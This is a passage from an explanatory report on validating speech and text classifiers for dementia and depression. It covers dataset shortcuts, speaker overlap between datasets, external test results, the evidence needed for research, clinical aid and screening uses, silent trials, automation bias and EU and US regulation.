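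Sun and colleagues' classifier may also have made little use of the shortcut. Its scores within Pitt were about the same for the original and cleaned versions, and slightly higher for the cleaned one, whereas noise removal cut the accuracy on whole recordings by 15 points in the earlier study. That study used a fine-tuned speech model. Sun and colleagues kept theirs frozen and trained only about 169,000 parameters, which may have left their classifier less able to pick up the background noise. If so, their result doesn't apply to classifiers that rely on the noise. Running the fine-tuned network from the silence experiment on the Lu corpus would test one that does.

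The Lu corpus may have a similar shortcut, if its patients and healthy people were also recorded under different conditions. A classifier that had learned the Pitt noise could then do well on both corpora. External test sets therefore need silence-only tests as much as benchmarks do.

### Favourable results and overlapping datasets

Dong and colleagues report much better transfer. They collected 13 datasets on Alzheimer's disease, depression and autism, trained models on one dataset and tested them on another for the same condition. Models trained on English datasets mostly had weighted F1 scores above 70% to 80%.

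For Alzheimer's disease, however, the English datasets largely contained the same people, because most of them come from Pitt. Dong and colleagues put 70% of Pitt in the training set, and in their description of the data they don't mention removing speakers who also appear in the other datasets. If they split Pitt randomly by speaker, about 34 of the 48 people in the ADReSS test set would have been in the training data. The depression results have the same weakness, because E-DAIC is an enlarged version of DAIC-WOZ.

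Their results on Greek speakers are a better guide. The official ADReSS-M training set contains 235 recordings, only eight of them in Greek, and all 46 test recordings are in Greek. A text model trained mainly on English classified 29 of the 46 correctly, and a multilingual version classified 34 correctly. The multilingual version would be expected to do better, but a speech model pretrained on Chinese also got 34, so small gaps between models mean little here. The Wilson interval for 34 of 46 runs from 60% to 84%.

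Pahar and colleagues report the most encouraging external result. Their training data came from British volunteers recorded online, many of whom had reported their own diagnoses. Because these diagnoses may have been wrong or out of date, the researchers replaced the labels with ones based on memory tests. They classed people who scored at least 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average as having MCI, and those at least 2.5 below as having dementia. Where scores from a standard screening test were available, they gave priority to those.

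| Test data | F1 with original labels | F1 with new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| ADReSS (48 people) | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| PROCESS-2 (400 people) | 0.77 | 0.85 |

On ADReSS, even the version with the original labels came close to the 0.83 scored by the BERT model fine-tuned on ADReSS itself, although its training data was collected from different people in another country about 40 years later. Age can't explain this, because the ADReSS organisers matched the two groups on age. The result is good evidence that the words people use to describe a picture carry information about dementia that isn't specific to the Pitt recordings.

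The evidence that the new labels helped is weaker. On ADReSS, the improvement from 0.81 to 0.86 corresponds to about two people, and Pahar and colleagues ran no significance tests on the external data. The three datasets also don't provide three independent confirmations, because ADReSS comes from Pitt and the PROCESS-2 speakers, though new, used the same online platform as the training speakers. The study used nine combinations of transcription software and language model, so the scores will be somewhat too high if the researchers picked the best combination separately for each test set.

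This was also a test of a British classifier on ADReSS, and transfer in one direction doesn't guarantee transfer in the other. The BERT model had 108 people in its training data, far fewer than the British classifiers had. The 56 descriptions in the Lu corpus would be an obvious external test for the BERT model, since the speakers describe the same picture in the same language. Sun and colleagues tested their trained classifiers on that corpus using only sound.

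### When the task or the diagnosis changes

Results are worse when the new speakers do a different task. Jiang, Zhou and Parde (2026), in *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on Pitt transcripts. Its average F1 was 0.80 on held-out Pitt transcripts, 0.53 on open-ended interviews and 0.42 on stories about the speaker's life. The model read only text, so differences between microphones can't directly explain the drop. The external test sets are tiny, with about 21 interviews and 18 life stories, of which only about two came from patients.

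A shortcut in the training data may have contributed. Jiang and colleagues describe their 1,290 or so Pitt transcripts as Cookie Theft descriptions, 1,044 of them by patients. But Sun and colleagues count only 309 Cookie Theft recordings of patients, and report that only patients did Pitt's three other tasks. The remaining 735 transcripts therefore probably come from those tasks. If so, a model could label more than half of the collection correctly just by detecting that the speaker wasn't describing the picture, which would help only on Pitt. Retraining on the Cookie Theft transcripts alone would show how much this shortcut matters.

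Adding interviews to the training data raised the F1 on other interviews from 0.53 to 0.84. This suggests a clinic could improve a classifier a lot by adding a modest number of its own recordings to the training data. However, the 0.84 is no longer an external result, because the classifier had already trained on interviews.

Datasets can also define the condition differently. In *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?*, Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on facial movements filmed in a German trial with 256 participants, half of them with depression. On the American E-DAIC interviews, the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.70. Clinicians made the German diagnoses in structured interviews, while the E-DAIC labels come from the PHQ-8 questionnaire, with a cut-off of 10 points.

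The German participants filled in the same questionnaire, so we can see how much the two definitions differ. Of the 127 people with a clinical diagnosis and a PHQ-8 score, 20 scored below 10. Of the 128 without a diagnosis, 31 scored 10 or more. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the clinical diagnosis would therefore agree with the questionnaire for only 204 of 255 people, or 80%. Some of the disagreement may reflect changes in mood, because participants completed the questionnaire at home before their visit. Even so, a model can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy in a comparison like this with no errors in detecting the condition it was trained on.

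## What to require before the classifier is used

A classifier needs more evidence if an error would do more harm or if people are less likely to catch it in time. Researchers could use a fine-tuned BERT model to compare groups of people, a doctor could use the same model as a second opinion, and a clinic could use it to choose who gets an appointment without a doctor reviewing the choice.

Researchers might use the model to test whether patients on a new drug describe the picture better than patients on a placebo. Nobody receives an individual result, and other researchers can catch a wrong conclusion by repeating the study. A doctor who also examines the patient can overrule a wrong score, but only if they notice it. In unaided screening, nobody checks the score. A false alarm usually comes to light at the follow-up appointment, but a patient with a false all-clear may not see a specialist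 for years. Software that excludes people, for instance from a job, has the same problem, because a rejected applicant rarely gets a chance to show that it was wrong.

### Evidence for each use

The sizes and limits in this table are judgements. The last column shows where a published standard covers the same ground.

| | Research measure | Aid to a clinician who examines the patient | Unaided screening or exclusion | Published standard |
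|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test size | About 65 ill and 45 healthy people | About 250 ill and 170 healthy | About 250 ill and 1,050 healthy | PROBAST+AI covers sample size |
| Untouched test data | Yes | Yes | Yes, held by someone other than the developer | PROBAST+AI covers leakage |
| Negative controls | Metadata, length and, for audio, silence | The same, plus the interviewer's turns if the input includes them | The same, repeated on local recordings | None |
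| Flip rate under expected changes | Similar in the groups compared | Whole interval below 10% | Whole interval below 5%, with flips counted in each direction | No numerical limit |
| External sites | One, if the new recordings differ from the benchmark | Two, one of them similar to the clinic | At least three, judged by the worst result | PROBAST+AI covers validation |
| Local prevalence | Not needed | Rough estimate | Measured in the people to be screened | PROBAST+AI covers representativeness |
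| Prospective results | Not needed | Silent trial, then clinicians compared with and without the score | Silent trial, then a randomised trial | CONSORT-AI covers reporting only |

The test sizes come from the margin-of-error formula, using the BERT model's sensitivity of 79% and specificity of 88%. They give a margin of 10 points for research and 5 points for an aid. Screening needs many more healthy people to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. With 1,050 healthy people, the margin for specificity is 2 points. At 5% prevalence, the positive predictive value would then be between about 22% and 28% if sensitivity stays fixed.

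Untouched data and negative controls matter for every use because the classifier's answers don't reveal leakage or shortcuts. Random flips do little harm in research because they average out over a group, but flips that affect one group more than another would look like a real difference. A tool that assists a doctor can be allowed more flips than a screening tool because the doctor can overrule some of them. The screening tool should pass even at the site where it performs worst, since no one can know in advance which site a new clinic will resemble.

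The ADReSS test set, with 24 people in each group, is too small to meet even the size requirement in the research column. Cross-validating on all 156 people would roughly meet that requirement, but not the others.

### What the standards cover

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for reporting studies that build or test a clinical prediction model. Following the checklist improves how a study is reported but doesn't improve the classifier. A team could follow it perfectly after testing on 48 people with no outside data, though readers would then be able to see the weakness.

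TRIPOD-LLM extends the checklist to language models. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* argues that these models need extra items because their answers vary randomly and the test data may be contaminated. Readers also need the exact prompt to repeat the test. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and found that many left out details of the prompts and the data, and that few shared their code.

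PROBAST+AI is for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, it has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both sets cover four domains: participants and data, predictors (the inputs), outcome, and analysis. Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, list the analysis domain's topics as sample size, validation, missing data, leakage and overfitting. Robustness to changed inputs isn't on their list, so a good rating doesn't replace a perturbation test.

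PROBAST+AI doesn't fix a sample size. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model with a binary outcome*, calculate one from the precision that the user wants, separately for each measure of performance. One of these measures is the ratio of observed to expected cases, which shows whether the model's probabilities are too high or too low overall. If the true ratio is 1, the number of people needed is

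n = (1 − π) / (π × SE²)

where π is the prevalence and SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. For a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.25, SE must be ln(1.25)/1.96, or 0.114. At 5% prevalence, that takes about 1,470 people, of whom about 73 would be ill. A balanced benchmark can't provide this check directly, however large it is, because its makers chose the number of cases themselves.

Speech classifiers also depend on equipment and software that can fail before the classifier runs. Berisha and colleagues recommend three checks, in order, from a framework for monitoring devices. Verification tests whether the equipment records accurately where people will use it. Analytical validation tests the software that turns recordings into measurements, for instance by comparing its pronoun counts with a person's. Clinical validation tests whether the result corresponds to the diagnosis.

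Berisha and colleagues observe that speech researchers tend to skip the first two checks and go straight to the diagnosis. They also warn that many common speech measurements vary a lot from day to day. A clinic should therefore record some people twice, a few days apart, and count how many are classified differently the second time. It can't detect this problem with a one-session benchmark such as ADReSS.

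### How published studies fare

Tornero-Costa, Martinez-Millana and colleagues (2023), in *Methodological and Quality Flaws in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 153 applications of AI in mental health research from 2016 to 2021 and rated only one as having a low risk of bias. The main problem was the analysis, which put 139 applications at high risk. Only 12 considered whether the sample gave enough statistical power, and 21 reported external validation. However, only 20 of the applications were about diagnosis and very few used text, so the findings apply more to the wider field than to classifiers like the BERT model.

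Four other reviews also found few studies at low risk: *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026), *Early Detection of Glottic Cancer Through Machine Learning and Acoustic Voice Analysis* (2026), *A critical review and classification of dementia risk assessment tools* and *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes*.

| Subject of the review | Studies rated | High risk of bias | Low risk of bias |
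|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 264 | 259 | 0 |
| Cancer of the vocal cords, from voice | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Future dementia, from risk factors | 49 | 41 | 5 |
| Diabetes after pregnancy | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Such ratings are strict by design, because one domain at high risk makes the whole study high risk. A study with an independent 80% chance of passing each of the four domains would pass all four only 41% of the time. The rating also does not distinguish proven faults from missing evidence. In the Parkinson's review, lacking an external test set counted against a study, and only 20 of the 264 studies had one.

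Reviewers can also reach different judgements about the same studies. When the Parkinson's reviewers reassessed sample size using a fixed rule, their judgements changed for 118 of the 264 studies, mostly becoming stricter. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept the older version of PROBAST because many of its studies predated the new one. Its reviewers expected a full PROBAST+AI assessment to reflect poor reporting more than demonstrated bias. "High risk" therefore means a study has not shown its result to be sound, and the reasons under "analysis" are more useful to a buyer than the overall label.

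Research on language models has similar gaps. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026) examined 201 studies from 2019 to 2024, most of which used BERT or a related model. They found no rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting and knew of no system in routine use in mental health care. In 122 of the papers, the number of participants was missing, so readers could not calculate a margin of error for the results. Only 17 said that trained clinicians had supplied the labels.

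Claims of external validation also need checking. In *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, Arias de la Torre, Dahl and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies that screened for depression. They write that eight tested only on data from the same source as the training data, but in their table they mark four as externally validated. Two of these four used only E-DAIC, or E-DAIC and the overlapping DAIC-WOZ, which would hardly count as external data.

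Arias de la Torre and colleagues conclude that the models perform about as well as the PHQ-9, a version of the PHQ-8 with one more question. But nine of the ten studies used a PHQ score as the correct answer. Agreement with a questionnaire can't show that a model detects depression equally well, because the model may reproduce the questionnaire's mistakes. That comparison requires a separate diagnosis, preferably from a clinical interview.

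### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the classifier runs on new patients as it would in normal use, but nobody treating them sees the results. Staff use the clinic's own microphones and transcription software. The researchers fix the model and threshold beforehand, and later compare the stored results with the patients' diagnoses. This tests the whole system on the local mix of patients without a wrong result affecting anyone's care.

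Everyone in the trial, or at least everyone the classifier flags and a random sample of those it clears, must get a full diagnosis. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people have dementia and the classifier flags 40 of them. If the clinic examines only the flagged people, it will miss the other ten, and the classifier's sensitivity will appear to be 100% instead of 80%.

In a silent trial, a memory clinic that assesses 20 new people a week, a quarter of them with dementia, would need about a year to see 254 people with dementia. Several clinics could share the work, which would also show how much the results differ between sites.

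Large prospective tests are feasible. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (Bašković and Pogorelić, 2026) describes one that enrolled 2,089 children at 11 emergency departments to test a risk calculator for appendicitis. The calculator had an AUC of 0.89 and performed better than an older score. In another prospective study, two established appendicitis scores did no better than an experienced surgeon. A dementia classifier also needs to be compared with experienced doctors, because a clinic gains little from software that is less accurate than its own doctors.

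Clinicians can predict outcomes more accurately than classifiers. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* (Grzenda and Widge, 2023) describes an external test of 22 published models for predicting psychosis in people at high risk. Only two reached an AUC of 0.7, and nine did no better than chance. The clinicians' ratings had an AUC of 0.75, higher than any model's.

### Trials that measure the effect on patients

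An accurate classifier may not help patients, for example if doctors ignore it or the clinic has no appointments for the people it flags. Testing whether it helps requires a trial that compares patients whose care uses the classifier with patients who receive usual care. Researchers often randomise whole clinics or groups of patients, because a doctor who has seen the score for one patient may treat the next one differently.

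Grzenda and Widge describe a trial of this kind with 951 patients with depression. A machine-learning model used questionnaires and background information to sort people into standard and complex cases. Complex cases went straight to intensive treatment, while the comparison group received the usual stepped care. The model-based approach raised the probability of improvement by 7% and cost about $140 more per patient. If the 7% means percentage points, that is about $2,000 for each additional person who improved. The trial supports the approach as a whole, but it doesn't show that a simpler rule for finding complex cases would have worked less well.

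That model did not read free text. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025) tested one that did, in *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder in hospitalized adults*. A neural network, smaller and simpler than BERT, read hospital notes and recommended some patients for a consultation with an addiction specialist. In the 16 months before the hospital introduced it, 1.35% of patients had such a consultation, compared with 1.51% in the eight months after. The researchers aimed to show that the software was no worse than relying on staff to spot these patients, and they did.

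The odds of readmission within 30 days were also 47% lower with the software, but the interval ran from 9% to 70%. The study compared two periods instead of randomising patients, so other changes at the hospital could explain some of the difference. A randomised trial would have separated the software's effect from the effects of those changes, and the CONSORT-AI guideline would apply to its report. CONSORT-AI adds 11 items to the usual list for randomised trials, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*.

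### Abstention and retesting

A classifier can abstain and leave the case to a doctor when its probability is close to the threshold. If the BERT model abstained on 12 of the 48 ADReSS test cases, and those 12 included six of its eight errors, it would be right about 34 of the remaining 36 people, or 94%.

Anyone reporting the 94% score must also report that the model answered only 75% of the time. The interval is still wide, at 82% to 98%, and choosing the cut-offs on the same 48 people would make the score too high. The cut-offs also need to fit the prevalence of the condition at the clinic.

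Abstention helps only with errors the model makes with low confidence. A classifier that relies on background noise may be wrong with high confidence, so the system should also reject recordings that are too short, too noisy or in the wrong language. A silent trial can show how many people would need a doctor's assessment as a result, and whether most of them come from one group, such as people with a strong accent.

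Any change to the model, prompt, threshold or transcription software creates a new classifier. The clinic should keep a fixed set of recordings, run the old and new versions on it, and count how many answers change in each direction. If answers are partly random, it should also rerun the old version as a control. If the proportion of answers that change between versions exceeds the agreed limit, the new version needs another silent trial before use.

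The fixed set of recordings must stay out of training and tuning. The clinic should add new recordings regularly, because the set gradually becomes a weaker test with repeated use. Some recordings need to come with a diagnosis, since a changed answer alone doesn't show whether the new answer is better.

### Does a human reviewer make a weak classifier safe?

If a doctor examines only the people whom the classifier flags, the doctor can dismiss false alarms but never sees the patients it missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 people at 5% prevalence, the BERT model flags about 40 patients and 119 healthy people. Suppose the doctor correctly recognises 90% of the flagged patients and 80% of the flagged healthy people. The positive predictive value then rises from 25% to 60%, but the overall sensitivity falls from 79% to 71%.

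This calculation assumes that the doctor makes an independent judgement. If the doctor accepts half of the flags and examines the rest properly, about 71 false alarms remain instead of 24, and the positive predictive value is only 35%.

Experiments show that people defer to software in this way. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even long experience gave only partial protection. The radiologists were choosing between several risk categories, so not every wrong rating would have changed a patient's treatment.

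Developers sometimes offer explanations as a safeguard, for instance by highlighting the words that most affected the score. Ebraheem and colleagues found 30 studies that explained the output of speech classifiers, but none had tested the explanations with the people meant to use them. An explanation might help a doctor spot a mistake, but it might also make a wrong answer more convincing.

The claim that a reviewer makes a weak classifier safe should therefore be tested. Researchers can give doctors the same cases with and without the score, including cases where the score is wrong, and compare their decisions. Asking doctors to record a judgement before they see the score should reduce deference to it, and shows how often doctors change their minds after seeing it. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* describes a similar separation outside the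 clinic, with external validation of the model and verification by reviewers as separate stages.

A reviewer also needs enough time and information to disagree with the classifier. A doctor who examines the patient has evidence that the classifier lacks, but an employee who approves hundreds of scores a day has little besides the score. A clinic that relies on that kind of review should meet the requirements for unaided screening.

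### Legal requirements in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Diagnostic software is normally high-risk if EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that marks exams or screens job applicants is generally high-risk too.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. In the instructions for use, developers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. The article sets no minimum accuracy or maximum flip rate. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

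These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which normally include medical devices. Existing medical device rules apply in the meantime.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software intended to diagnose disease as a medical device. Federal law exempts some software that supports a health professional's decision, but only if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A neural network that returns "dementia" without usable reasons would probably not meet that condition. Software that gives its result directly to patients doesn't qualify for the exemption.

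In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers keep test data independent of training data, report results with confidence intervals and show performance in relevant subgroups. The agency also lets developers submit a plan that describes the changes they intend to make and how they will test each one. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.
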